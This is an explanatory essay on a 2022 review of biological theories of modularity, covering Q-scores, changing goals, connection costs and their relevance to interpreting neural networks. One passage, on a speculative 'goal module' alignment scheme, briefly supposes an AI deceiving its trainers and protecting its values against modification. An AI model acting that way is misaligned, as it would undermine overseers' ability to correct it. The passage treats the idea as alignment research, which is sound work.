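# "Theories of Modularity in the Biological Literature": the 2022 review and its bearing on neural networks

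## What the 2022 review asked, and how modularity is measured

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into modules, which are parts that interact much more within themselves than with each other. Living things are modular at many scales. Humans have a separate heart and liver, and the cells of each interact mostly with cells of the same organ. Proteins contain subunits that still work when fused to a different protein. Swapping a receptor circuit in a bacterium makes the bacterium follow a different chemical, and changing particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs.

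Simulated evolution usually produces designs that aren't modular. Researchers have used genetic algorithms, which are search methods that copy, mutate and select candidate designs over many generations, to design logic circuits and small neural networks (programs made of simple units joined by weighted connections). The resulting designs often do their job well, but their wiring is typically so tangled that no part is separate from the rest. Since natural evolution works by the same steps, it presumably has some ingredient that the usual simulation lacks.

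John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), described this puzzle in a blog post, *Evolution of Modularity* (2019). The post follows chapter 15 of *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon, and proposes that changes in the environment lead to modularity. Animals must breathe, eat, move and reproduce, and a new habitat may change the food without changing the air. On Alon's account, needs that vary independently lead to organs that can vary independently. Needs that never vary should lead to systems that aren't modular, and Alon's example is the ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins. Its task hardly changes from one organism to another, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. These examples fit the theory, but there are only a few of them, and Wentworth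 had seen no quantitative evidence that natural environments change in the way the theory requires.

Callum McDougall, Avery Griffin (who posted as "Avery") and Lucius Bushnaq published the review, "Theories of Modularity in the Biological Literature", on 4 April 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They had formed a team, with Wentworth as their mentor, at that year's AI Safety Camp, where new collaborators work together online on a research proposal. They posted a companion piece introducing their own project on the same day. None of them had done alignment research before, and the two posts took about ten weeks of part-time work. Three more posts followed. Callum McDougall (2022) notes in *Selection Theorems: Modularity*, the page that collects all five, that the work continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

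The team's two April posts differ on how widely machine-learning systems lack modularity. The review describes current systems in general as highly non-modular, and singles out genetic algorithms as the surprising case. The companion post limits the claim to networks produced by genetic algorithms, and adds that modern deep-learning networks apparently do show some modular structure. This narrower claim requires explaining both why genetic algorithms fail to produce modules and why ordinary training sometimes produces them without being designed to.

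### The four explanations

McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq sorted the biologists' answers into four categories. The first is changing goals. When the environment keeps changing one part of an organism's task but not the rest, a modular design can adapt by changing one module. The second is specialisation. Even in a stable environment, an organism with separate parts can improve one function without damaging the others. The third is direct selection, in which modularity makes possible a useful adaptation that a non-modular design could hardly reach. The fourth is connection cost, which Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012). Under this hypothesis, links between parts take resources to build and maintain, so selection removes the unnecessary ones, and modules appear as a by-product.

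For each explanation, the team states the basic idea, looks for biological examples that fit it and summarises the evidence. The evidence is thin for a literature review, with five papers in all and no more than two for any one explanation. The team also says how they might test each explanation except specialisation, which they left out because they thought changing goals covered its main idea. Their first test of changing goals, an attempt to repeat the main published experiment, had already failed.

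The four leave out some explanations that biologists have suggested. Gene duplication and mutations with no effect on fitness could also produce modules, even if modularity brings no advantage. The omission makes sense for a team interested in selection, but it affects how to interpret a measurement of modularity, as some figures below will show.

### The Q-score

To compare these explanations, researchers need a number for how modular a network is. The usual choice is the Q-score, which the physicists Newman and Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It applies to a graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by connections, together with some proposed division of the nodes into modules. The score is the share of connections that fall inside modules, minus the share that one would expect there by chance:

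Q = the sum, over all modules, of l/L − (d/2L)²

Here L is the number of connections in the whole network, and l is the number inside the module. The module's total degree, d, is the sum of the connection counts of its nodes, so a connection inside the module adds two to d and a connection leading out of it adds one.

The first term, l/L, is the share of all connections that the module contains. The second is the share expected by chance. Cutting every connection in the middle would leave 2L loose ends, and a fraction d/2L of them would belong to the module. If the ends were then rejoined at random, the probability that both ends of a new connection belonged to the module would be about (d/2L)².

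Two triangles joined by a single connection make a convenient example. There are six nodes and seven connections, so L = 7. Suppose that each triangle is a module. It has three internal connections, so l = 3. Two of its nodes have two connections each and the third, which holds the bridge to the other triangle, has three, so d = 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 3/7 − 1/4, and the network scores

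Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36.

If all six nodes are in one module, every connection is internal, so the first term is 7/7 = 1. The module also has all fourteen loose ends, so the second term is 1 as well, and Q is 0. Newman and Girvan subtracted the chance level because without it, leaving any network undivided would give the maximum score. Poor divisions also score badly. Moving one of the two bridge nodes into the opposite triangle's module lowers Q from 0.36 to 0.12.

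In practice nobody knows the right division beforehand, so a computer searches for the division with the highest score, and that becomes the network's score. Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong community structure typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. They tested their method on a university karate club that had split in two after a dispute over fees. Using only a record of friendships from before the split, the method divided the members into two groups with a Q of about 0.4, and one version of it placed every member in the faction they joined.

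A pack of cards shows how Q ranks divisions into different numbers of modules. If two cards are connected whenever they share a suit or a rank, dividing the pack into four suits gives a Q of 0.55, two pairs of suits gives 0.37, and thirteen ranks gives 0.12. The pack comes from Stephen Fowler's *Identification of Natural Modularity* (June 2022), which readers can easily mistake for part of the review team's project. Wentworth supervised both, but Fowler's work was in a different programme, now called MATS. Fowler started from another measure, the normalised cut, whose values are not comparable between divisions into different numbers of parts. To get around this, he proposed that a number of modules is natural if exactly one division into that many parts is best. For the pack, the natural numbers are 1, 4, 13 and 52. Two is not natural, because there are three equally good ways of pairing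 the suits. A member of the review's team welcomed the attempt in a comment, but objected that many other rules for choosing a division were possible and that nothing yet showed this one to be right.

### Why the raw score needs rescaling

A Q-score is hard to interpret without knowing the range of scores possible for that kind of network. The highest possible score is often well below 1. Even if the two triangles above had no bridge between them, dividing them into two modules would give a Q of only 0.5. The lowest is often well above 0, because the search for the best division finds clusters even in random wiring. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity in gene regulatory networks* adds that chance clusters appear more easily when there are few connections. A process that only removes connections can therefore raise Q.

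Hence the normalised Q-score:

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

Qrand is the average score of comparable networks with random connections, and Qmax is the highest score such a network could get. A network no more modular than a random one gets 0, and one as modular as possible gets 1.

*Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning*, a simulation study of how gene networks lay out an animal's body, shows how much this matters. Its random networks had a Q of about 0.29, while networks the researchers deliberately built from modules reached about 0.65. If we use 0.65 as a stand-in for the maximum, a network with a Q of 0.45 has a Qm of about 0.44, which places it a little under halfway between the random networks and the modular ones.

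The figure of 0.45 comes from the same study and is the score of networks that evolved by mutation alone, with no task to perform. Networks that evolved under selection for a working body plan scored well below that, only slightly above random wiring. So in that simulation, mutation alone made networks more modular, and selection did nothing to increase their modularity. A positive Qm rules out random wiring as the explanation, but to show that selection is responsible, an experimenter also has to compare the result with networks that mutated in the same way without selection.

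The Q-score measures only connections. Specialisation, which means that a part is suited to one function, is a separate property, and a network can have specialised units that are connected to everything around them. "Theories of Modularity in the Biological Literature" uses Qm for lack of a better measure, since the number of connections between two parts of a network is at best a rough guide to how much information passes between them.

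### Why alignment researchers cared

Wentworth's 2019 post was about biology, which it contrasted with genetic algorithms. Wentworth later reasoned that if systems that pursue goals tend to develop modules that mirror their environment, then trained neural networks should have internal parts that people familiar with that environment can recognise. This would help interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. Someone explaining how to tell a cat from a dog talks about whiskers, mouths and the shape of the face. If a network had a module for each of these, a researcher could study them one at a time. The team treated whether networks have such recognisable modules as an open question, since a network might well divide into modules that match no human concept.

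Their larger aim was what Wentworth calls a selection theorem, a result about which internal structures an optimisation process will tend to produce, and under what conditions. Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) gives the coherence theorems of decision theory as an example. These theorems show that any betting strategy that no other strategy beats outright is equivalent to maximising expected utility, so a process that weeds out beaten strategies should leave agents that behave as if they had a utility function and a set of probabilities. But there may be nothing inside such an agent that corresponds to the utility function. A theorem about modularity would describe internal structure directly. It would also apply to systems that aren't agents, which would meet an objection in DragonGod's review of Wentworth's post that some powerful AI systems, such as language models that have only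 been pretrained, do not fit the usual picture of an agent, and that the programme should cover whatever optimisation produces.

Selection theorems could save interpretability researchers from starting over with each new network. Wentworth's *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (June 2022) sketches the procedure. A researcher finds a recognisable structure in one network, uses a theorem to identify the feature of the training data that produced it, and then predicts where the same feature will have produced structure in another network, perhaps one with a quite different design. Wentworth admitted that the theorems themselves were still missing.

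The team's most ambitious hope was that an AI agent's goal might sit in its own module, much as people seem able to keep what they want somewhat apart from what they believe and how they plan. They imagined training an agent to navigate a small two-dimensional world while repeatedly changing its objective. Since only the objective would change and the navigation skills would stay useful, training might favour a separate "goal module" that researchers could find and inspect.

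From there they sketched a way to build a safe superintelligence. Developers would first train a system weak enough for them to understand and correct, until its goals were good. They would then locate the parameters that hold those goals, freeze them, and train everything else to far greater ability. They would have to design this second stage so that the system always did better by using its old goal module than by growing a new one. A reader asked why freezing was necessary, since an agent with good values might keep them through further training. The reply was that an agent too weak to deceive its trainers is probably also too weak to protect its values while they modify it.

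The team highly doubted that the scheme would work. They thought researchers still understood agents and selection far too poorly to outline real alignment strategies, and they offered the scheme as a story about why improving that understanding might matter.

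## Simulated evolution with changing goals, and the failed attempt to repeat it

The main evidence that changing goals produce modularity comes from Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon's 2005 paper, *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*. They used a genetic algorithm to evolve logic circuits in one experiment and small neural networks in another. In each, they compared a fixed goal with modularly varying goals (MVG), which means switching repeatedly between goals that combine the same subtasks in different ways. The 2022 review describes the paper as using both neural networks and genetic algorithms, as if these were alternatives, but the neural networks were themselves evolved with a genetic algorithm.

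### The 2005 experiments

The circuits consisted of NAND gates, components whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each circuit received four inputs, and the fixed goal was to compute

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W).

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so the circuit had to output true only if X differed from Y and Z differed from W. In the runs with changing goals, Kashtan and Alon started with this goal and switched between AND and OR every 20 generations. The two XOR subtasks stayed the same.

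Circuits evolved under the fixed goal had a normalised Q-score (Qm) of 0.12, close to that of random wiring, while those evolved under switching goals reached 0.54. The circuits from switching goals typically had one module for each XOR and a third that combined their outputs, so evolution could adapt them to a new goal by rewiring a few connections. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) shows a non-modular circuit with 10 gates and a modular one with 11, so the modular design is slightly wasteful for either goal alone.

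Switching goals also made evolution faster. Perfect solutions appeared after about 1,400 generations, compared with 9,000 under the fixed goal. In later simulations by the same laboratory, the speedup was greater for harder goals. It grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a problem that took ten times as long had about five times the speedup.

In the second experiment, the retina task, a neural network received an image four pixels wide and two high, and certain patterns in the left or right half counted as objects. The fixed goal was to report whether there was an object on both sides. In the switching runs, this goal alternated with reporting whether there was an object on at least one side. Qm was 0.15 under the fixed goal and 0.35 under switching. The more modular networks had a part for each side of the image and a small final part that combined their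 outputs. Only the final part had to change when the goal switched.

Modularity did not appear when Kashtan and Alon switched between unrelated goals. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) summarises a follow-up study from the same laboratory, which found that switching between goals with shared subtasks generally sped evolution up a lot, while switching between unrelated goals did so only sometimes. The proposed reason for the speed-up is that a switch can move a population away from a design that is better than similar designs but far from the best. Modularity declines once the goals stop changing. According to Kashtan and colleagues, non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually score slightly better, so under a fixed goal evolution quickly finds a mutation that connects two modules and raises fitness.

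### Why switching could produce modules

Kashtan and colleagues wanted a case simple enough to solve with algebra. In their smallest example, a system turns two inputs into two outputs, and four numbers describe how strongly each output depends on each input. The system's fitness is

F = F₀ − ε × (sum of the squares of the four numbers) − (squared distance between actual and desired outputs)

F₀ is the fitness of a perfect system with no penalty. The small number ε sets the penalty for strong dependence relative to the importance of getting the right answer.

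Suppose the inputs (1, 1) should produce the outputs (1, 1). Let a and b be the strengths with which the first output depends on the first and second inputs. The goal requires a + b = 1, which many pairs of numbers satisfy. The penalty on connection strengths, a² + b², is 1 for the modular choice of a = 1 and b = 0, but falls to its minimum of ½ when a = b = ½. So under this fixed goal, evolution settles on a design in which each output depends on both inputs.

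Now suppose that the goal alternates with another, in which the inputs (1, −1) should produce the outputs (1, −1). This requires a − b = 1. The solution with the smallest coefficients for this goal alone again mixes the two inputs, with a = ½ and b = −½. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both equations. Selection pushes the system towards the line a + b = 1 under the first goal and towards a − b = 1 under the second. Repeated switching moves it to the modular design, where the lines cross. By the same reasoning, the second output comes to depend only on the second input.

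The model also explains why alternating goals can speed up evolution. If the four numbers change in proportion to how much each change improves fitness, a system with a fixed goal approaches the line of correct solutions at a rate of 4 + 2ε, then moves along the line to the fittest solution at a rate of 2ε. With ε = 0.01, the second stage is about 200 times slower than the first. When the goals alternate rapidly, the average rate is 2 + 2ε in every direction, so there is no slow stage.

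This speedup differs from the one in the circuit experiment. With a fixed goal, the model system gives the right answer almost immediately and then slowly reduces its cost, whereas the circuits were slow to reach the right answer at all. Kashtan and colleagues compare the line to plateaus in more complicated systems, where many designs do equally well and selection gives little direction. The comparison is plausible, but the model does not prove that it holds for circuits.

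A larger gap is that the model does not explain why evolution would favour a design that is easy to rewire, as it seemed to in the circuits and the retina networks. One design satisfies both of the model's goals, so nothing has to change when the goal switches. With rapid switching, the average fitness is the same, apart from a rescaling of the cost, as it would be under a single fixed goal that requires both pairs of outputs. The model does explain how alternating goals can rule out tangled designs.

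### The 2022 team's definition and search argument

McDougall, Griffin and Bushnaq noticed that the papers proposing MVG relied on intuition to decide which changes were modular, so they wrote their own definition. A change from one goal to another is modular if a network that does well on the first goal can be turned into one that does well on the second by changing parameters (adjustable numbers, such as connection weights) within only a single module. On the retina task, for example, a network for "left and right" and a network for "left or right" could share everything except the final part.

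For simplicity, the team took "doing well" to mean getting the best possible score, and considered only networks with many more parameters than the task needs. The definition requires only that a suitable pair of networks exists, not that any human would think of it or any search would find it.

They explained why a search might find it by counting the parameters that have to change. When the goal switches, a non-modular network may have to adjust nearly all its parameters, because changing one part disturbs the others. In a modular network, if the one module that must change holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth as many dimensions. With 100 parameters and ten possible settings for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, but with ten parameters there are only 10¹⁰.

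Real search methods don't try every combination, so the speedup depends on the method. The team considered gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that reduces error. They guessed that near a solution, its search time grows in proportion to something between the square root of the number of parameters and the number itself. On that guess, a tenfold reduction in parameters would make adaptation between about three and ten times faster. They expected a larger speedup further from a solution, where the search can get stuck, and they left open how the argument would apply to genetic algorithms.

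A commenter found a serious problem with the definition. A network can often do its job with about 10% of its parameters. Any two goals would then count as modularly related, because changing only that 10% would be enough to switch from one to the other. The problem is worst in networks with many spare parameters, and the team had restricted the definition to those networks.

The commenter suggested two repairs and saw difficulties with both. One was to call a change more modular if it needs fewer parameters, but this would mostly measure how easy the easier goal is. The other was to discard irrelevant parameters before applying the definition, but then someone would have to define "irrelevant" in a way that a network couldn't satisfy by a technicality. Bushnaq accepted the objection and thought the second repair was more promising. Until someone works out that repair, the definition fits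 the examples that inspired it but doesn't reliably exclude unrelated goals, which produced no modularity in 2005.

### The failed replication

The team tried to repeat the retina experiment first and left the circuits for later, because the neural networks were simpler to implement. The published effect was weaker in the neural networks than in the circuits. The team's networks did not become modular under either fixed or switching goals, and changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference.

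They called the replication only "mostly" failed because they had not tried the circuits or copied the 2005 method exactly. In particular, they used simpler ways of choosing which networks became parents. According to Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, the 2005 paper used a population of 600 divided into "islands". Every ten generations, Kashtan and Alon copied the 50 best networks on each island to all the others. Islands can preserve different designs for longer than a single mixed population, so they may affect what a search finds. The team thought such details should not matter if MVG is as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested.

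Kashtan and Alon's 2005 experiment also limited the number of incoming connections and penalised size, which could matter more because both rules discourage dense wiring. The replication team does not say whether it kept either rule. The rules cannot have produced the modularity alone, since they also applied to the fixed-goal networks, which scored only 0.15. But changing goals may produce modularity only when connections are also limited in some way. If the replication dropped the rules, its failure would suggest this, and would not show that the 2005 result was wrong.

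The team considered two explanations. The first is that repeated switching tunes a network to that particular switch. Some tangled design may need even fewer changes than a modular one to get from "and" to "or" and back, and a search that rewards this switch hundreds of times may find it. Modular designs would then have an advantage only when a change is new. The team took this idea from Clune and colleagues, whose modular networks, evolved with a connection cost, adapted faster than tangled ones to a single switch. The second explanation is that the search could not find the modular solutions.

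The tuning explanation fits the replication but does not easily explain the original result. Kashtan and Alon repeatedly switched between the same two goals and still got modular networks, so something else must have kept their networks from becoming non-modular and specialized for those two goals. Starting the search from a hand-built modular network could help distinguish the explanations. If the network stayed modular under repeated switching, the difficulty would lie in finding such networks. If it lost its modularity while adapting faster at each switch, that would support the tuning explanation.

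The team proposed a different test, randomly sampled modularly varying goals (RMVG). The goals would still share their subtasks, but each goal would appear only once, or too rarely for the network to become tuned to it. If tuning was the problem, modular networks should appear without any connection cost. The team recognised that the search might instead fail to settle on any good solution.

The retina task offers few goals for such a test, since there are only sixteen ways to turn two yes-or-no answers into one. In a later post, the team suggested showing a network two handwritten digits and training it to output *a* times the first plus *b* times the second. The values of *a* and *b* would change periodically, and the network would have to infer them from its errors, but reading the digits would always be useful.

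In that post, the team also asked for outside help, because only one member was programming experiments. They particularly wanted someone to repeat the circuit experiment, and Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it. They reported no run of that code there or in their next post, which was about measuring modularity, and they were still waiting for basic experimental data. A reader later tried varying goals on digits, which tested the general idea but did not repeat the 2005 work. Bushnaq still believed that adaptation and modularity were connected, but accepted that connection costs also played a significant part.

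### Whether natural environments change this way

Even a successful replication would not show whether goals in nature share subtasks, because the experimenters choose goals that do. Clune and colleagues shared Wentworth's doubt about natural environments and concluded that nobody knows how much of the modularity in nature MVG can explain. The 2009 model gives some reason for doubt, because in its larger versions most sets of inputs and desired outputs cannot be divided into independent groups, which makes modular goals a special case.

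The team expected such goals in nature because of the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that a small summary of one part of the world captures most of what is relevant to another part, and that many kinds of mind will use the same summaries. If so, parts of the environment that interact only through these summaries, such as temperature and terrain, should be able to change separately. The natural abstraction hypothesis is also unproven, however, and biologists have looked for more direct evidence in bacteria.

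Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, compared 117 bacterial species. A metabolic network is a map of the chemical reactions in a cell, with the chemicals as nodes and the reactions as connections. They ranked the species' habitats in six classes, from the most constant (bacteria that can live only with a host) to the most variable (soil bacteria). Qm tended to be higher in species from more variable habitats, with a correlation of 0.63. In these species, modules also tended to match recognised functions, such as making amino acids.

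Two related bacteria suggest how a constant habitat could reduce modularity. *E. coli* moves between animal guts and the outside world, where it may find histidine (an amino acid) or purines (components of DNA) ready-made. It has separate pathways for making them and can use one without the other. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, so it always makes histidine. Its purine pathway can rely on a chemical that the histidine pathway produces, and the two have partly merged.

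The correlation of 0.63 across species is less secure than it looks, partly because bacteria in variable habitats also tend to have larger networks. The correlation was still 0.59 when Parter and colleagues reduced every network to 60 nodes, but it fell to 0.24 when they controlled statistically for network size. The species were also spread unevenly across the six habitat classes. Three of the classes together contained only 12 of the 117 species, and only three species came from soil. The researchers acknowledged that their network maps were incomplete and left out the direction of reactions.

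The correlation disappeared when the maps were more complete. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the species with a newer database of reactions and found a correlation of −0.03. The same method gave 0.31 with an older version of the database, so differences in method are unlikely to explain the disappearance. The update had enlarged the networks by an average of 59% in chemicals and 69% in connections. In bacteria from constant habitats, it tended to add whole new pathways. In those from variable habitats, more of the new connections joined chemicals already on the map, and Takemoto speculated that this blurred the modules.

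Takemoto and Borjigin (2011), in *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, also found no link between habitat variability and modularity in archaea, another large group of single-celled organisms. This is weak evidence, because archaeal habitats differ less in variability. Takemoto also reports that Zhou and Nakhleh found no link in a wider range of species. In *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, Zhou and Nakhleh note that even if the correlation were real, causation could run the other way. Bacteria that were already modular might adapt more easily and so spread into more varied habitats.

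Takemoto did not reject the effect of habitat, and suggested that the six-class ranking might be too crude to detect it. The ranking has a more basic fault as a test of MVG, because it measures how much a habitat varies but not whether it varies in a modular way. A habitat where everything changes at once could rank as highly variable yet resemble the unrelated goals that produced no modularity in the 2005 simulations. A better test would compare habitats by which nutrients come and go independently, and check whether the pathways for those nutrients are the ones that form separate modules.

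## Simulated evolution with fixed goals: specialisation, inherited architecture and connection costs

The review's other three explanations do not require a changing environment, which is an advantage because some modular parts of organisms seem to have kept the same function for a very long time. The gene network that divides a fruit fly's body into segments works similarly across many insects, and it seems unlikely that the demands on those segments still fluctuate in a modular way. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, used this example to argue that modularity must also have a cause that works under constant conditions.

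### Specialisation

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner simulated networks of ten genes, each either on or off. The genes switch one another on and off until the network settles into a stable pattern. The same network can settle into different patterns in different parts of a body because the cells start in different states. This is part of how cells with the same genes come to do different jobs.

The experiment had 200 separate populations. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled reliably into one pattern. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce both the old pattern and a new one, depending on the starting state. Half the genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other half had opposite states. Modularity rose in most populations. An example network from the end of the first stage has a Q-score of 0.18, and one from the end of the second has 0.39.

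Their explanation is that the two groups of genes interfere with each other. A gene that has to stay on in both patterns will fail to do so if it is controlled mainly by genes that change, and a gene that has to change can't if its controllers stay the same. Selection therefore removes connections between the groups, and each group becomes a module.

The controls support this. Modularity did not rise when selection favoured only one pattern, or when there was no selection. It also did not rise when all ten genes differed between the patterns, although the networks still learned to produce both, because the genes then all switch together and there are no separate groups to interfere with each other. Adding a third pattern that split the genes into smaller groups produced more modules. A new pattern that recombined the modules' existing states evolved much faster than a random one. Modularity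 also lasted for at least 10,000 more generations, whereas modularity that evolves under changing goals declines once the goals stop changing.

The review's summary of this paper is roughly right, but it says that the patterns must overlap considerably, though modularity also rose when seven of the ten genes differed. The review also gives a different reason for modules, that separate parts can improve independently. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's own mechanism instead requires one set of genes to do two jobs. They treat the review's reason as a separate hypothesis, in which selection changes one trait while holding others steady, and report that population-genetic models of it had failed to produce an increase in modularity.

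That is also how they distinguish it from modularly varying goals (MVG), where the genes have to mutate after every switch. Bushnaq thought the two were nearly the same. In both cases a network has two goals that require mostly the same work, and in the gene networks the starting state, rather than a mutation, switches between them. The 2009 algebraic model gives this view some support, since a single design satisfied both of its alternating goals. But the team used the similarity as a reason not to test specialisation, which seems wrong, because their failure to get modules from switching goals does not show whether modules would appear in a network that had to meet both goals at once.

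There were at least two follow-up studies, though the team knew of none. Shin and MacCarthy (2015), in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated a host and a parasite that evolve in response to each other. The parasite does well by matching the host's pattern of gene activity, much as a cuckoo's egg mimics its host's eggs, and the host does well by being different. They reproduced the 2010 result with the original model, but in their own model modularity did not rise under any settings they tried. It also did not rise when only half the genes took part in the contest, or in variants that mixed features of the two models.

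They concluded that modularity evolves only under very specific conditions. They suspected that the most important condition was random disturbance of the network's starting state, which the 2010 model included. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, Espinosa-Soto's 2018 study, is evidence against this, because modularity rose there even without disturbances, although disturbances made the effect stronger. It may matter more that the host and parasite faced one target at a time, while the 2010 networks had to produce both patterns.

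Shin and MacCarthy also tried switching between the two logic goals from the 2005 circuit experiment, and again found no increase in modularity. This is weak evidence against MVG because the average score never rose above 0.75, which a network can get while ignoring its inputs. Always answering "false" is correct for 12 of the 16 possible inputs under the "and" goal, as is always answering "true" under the "or" goal. The typical network had probably not learned the shared subtasks that separate modules would have handled.

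The 2018 study tested whether gene networks might be modular simply because they have few connections. It measured modularity in standard deviations above the average for random networks with the same number of connections. Selection for a second pattern raised average modularity from −0.14 to 2.57. In much denser networks, with about 70 of the 100 possible connections, it still rose to 1.29. Making the networks sparser increased modularity further when they had to produce two patterns, but not when they had to produce one. Sparseness therefore strengthened the effect of selection, but was neither necessary for modularity nor enough to produce it.

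Espinosa-Soto also examined 12 real gene networks from plants and animals, and all of them were more modular than their random counterparts. Each network can produce several activity patterns, which fits the theory, but a proper test would also need networks that produce only one pattern.

### Whether organs show specialisation or modularity

A commenter on the review complained that it did not distinguish specialisation from modularity. The commenter sees organs as examples of specialisation whose cells are close together for practical reasons. Muscle cells have to line up so that their forces combine, and digestive cells have to be near the food. If bodies could teleport materials and signals, heart cells and digestive cells might be scattered at random, with a direct link from the lungs to every cell, and a map of the connections would not look very modular. Neural networks on a computer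 have something like teleportation, since connecting distant units is no harder than connecting nearby ones. Yet they can contain specialised units, such as ones that detect curves in images.

Bushnaq replied that the two properties were closely connected, though not the same. A cell is good at pumping blood ultimately because of how its atoms are connected, so the same general theory might explain both why individual cells specialise and why cells of one kind form a separate organ. Distance could not be the whole explanation, because networks on computers are sometimes modular even when distance plays no part.

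The commenter thought that these were two questions with different answers, and explained the first by describing a chemical factory with only one well-mixed tank. The tank might be able to make two products, but each has its own ideal acidity and salt level. With eleven products, the compromises would be severe and the engineer would want a second tank. The inside of a cell is roughly such a tank. For example, a stomach cell that makes acid needs a steady level of potassium, while a neuron sends signals by letting the level change quickly.

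Bushnaq thought one cell might be able to do both jobs, since evolution might have found a way of signalling without potassium. Small neural networks often do well even when every part is connected to every other. The commenter replied that other chemicals would have drawbacks too, so a shared tank would always involve a compromise.

The factory analogy explains well why different jobs end up in different cells, but not why cells with the same job sit together. It applies to neural networks only where two tasks have to share the same units. Still, the gene-network simulations give Bushnaq some support, because the demand for specialised patterns of activity produced separate groups of connections.

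### Direct selection and inherited architecture

If no single-tank design could do the job at all, organisms would need modules to survive. Bushnaq identified this as the review's third explanation, direct selection, and did not favour it.

The review's evidence for direct selection comes from interference between tasks. Suppose one network has to classify two unrelated images, and some of its units contribute to both answers. Changing the connections into one of these units to correct the first answer will also shift the second, so progress on one task can undo progress on the other. Separate units for each image would avoid this, but a search that starts from a mixed network tends to create connections between the tasks that are hard to remove later.

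The review cites *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, by Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi. Its simulated organisms inherit the layout of their network as well as the strengths of its connections, so in principle they could inherit separate parts from the start. The review objects that the researchers chose the structure beforehand, and so did not explain how it would evolve.

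That objection is hard to reconcile with the review's own description, because selection can change a layout that organisms inherit. It also conflicts with how Clune and colleagues cite the paper. They list it among attempts to evolve modular neural networks that failed without help, such as learning during an organism's life, carefully designed changing goals, or mutations strongly biased towards modules. If they are right, the difficulty was that evolution did not find the modular layout without help. The review's underlying question of how evolution finds such a layout is still a good one.

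The team also pointed out that if direct selection were the main cause, there should be tasks that non-modular networks cannot solve. Clune and colleagues found many non-modular networks that solved the retina task perfectly, so it is not one of those tasks. However, without a connection cost, they needed 320 runs to get 50 that produced a perfect network, compared with 110 runs with a connection cost. Modularity may therefore make a solution easier to find even where it isn't necessary.

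### Connection costs

Clune and colleagues compared selection for performance alone with selection for both performance and low connection cost. The networks did the retina task with a fixed "and" goal. Each kind of selection was run 50 times, with a population of 1,000 networks over 25,000 generations. A network's connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of its connections, with the nodes placed to minimise that sum. The cost counted in selection only a quarter of the time, so that performance mattered more.

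| Median result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q-score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation times are for networks that already did their first task perfectly.

These are raw Q-scores, and the networks with a cost had fewer connections, so sparseness could explain part of the difference. In the 2018 study, random networks of ten nodes scored 0.28 on average with 20 connections and 0.14 with 50. A connection cost also raised Q when the task was to report whether any four pixels were on, which does not divide into parts.

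However, sparseness cannot easily explain how well the modules matched the task. The best division of the network put the left and right inputs in different modules in 56% of runs with a connection cost and in none without one. In 39% of runs with a cost, and in none without one, the network also had one node that gave the correct answer for the left side and another that did so for the right.

To find out why a connection cost had this effect, Clune and colleagues looked for the best-performing network at every combination of cost and modularity. About 10⁹⁰ networks were possible, too many to check, so they used a search that rewarded both good performance and combinations it had not yet found. Networks with perfect scores turned up across the whole range, including many with high connection costs and low modularity. Selection for performance alone therefore does little to move a population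 away from non-modular networks. The perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were highly modular, so adding a cost pushes the population towards them.

Several checks support the result. Basing the cost on the number of connections worked about as well as basing it on their length, but replacing the cost with a random number did not work. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one neither reduced the number of connections nor produced modules. The effect also appeared on two sets of logic problems, and another research group found it when evolving the layout of computer chips.

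A connection cost and MVG together produced more modularity than either alone. At the best switching rate, MVG without a connection cost produced about as much modularity as a connection cost did under a fixed goal. The review reports only the combined effect, but the result for MVG alone matters more to the team's failed replication because it shows that a separate group got modules from changing goals on the same retina task. Clune and colleagues suggest that a connection cost might create the first modules and selection for rapid adaptation might then strengthen them, but only once there is enough modularity to speed up adaptation.

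The review's one clear mistake about this paper is its claim that the best networks evolved for performance alone did better than the best ones evolved with a connection cost. It uses this claim to explain why selection for performance alone doesn't produce modules. Both kinds of run produced networks with perfect scores, so their best networks performed equally well. The mistake may come from a passage in which Clune and colleagues mention the common view that the best non-modular design usually outperforms the best modular one. Their own explanation is that non-modular networks can perform just as well as modular ones, so selection for performance does not remove them.

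Whether a cost favours modules depends on the system and on what the cost applies to. In the logic circuits used to study changing goals, the modular example has one more gate than the non-modular one, so a penalty on gates would favour the non-modular circuit. A penalty on connections would do the same, because every gate has two inputs. In the retina networks, nodes can have different numbers of connections, so evolution can remove a connection between the two halves without losing a useful node.

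### Costs in living things, and locality

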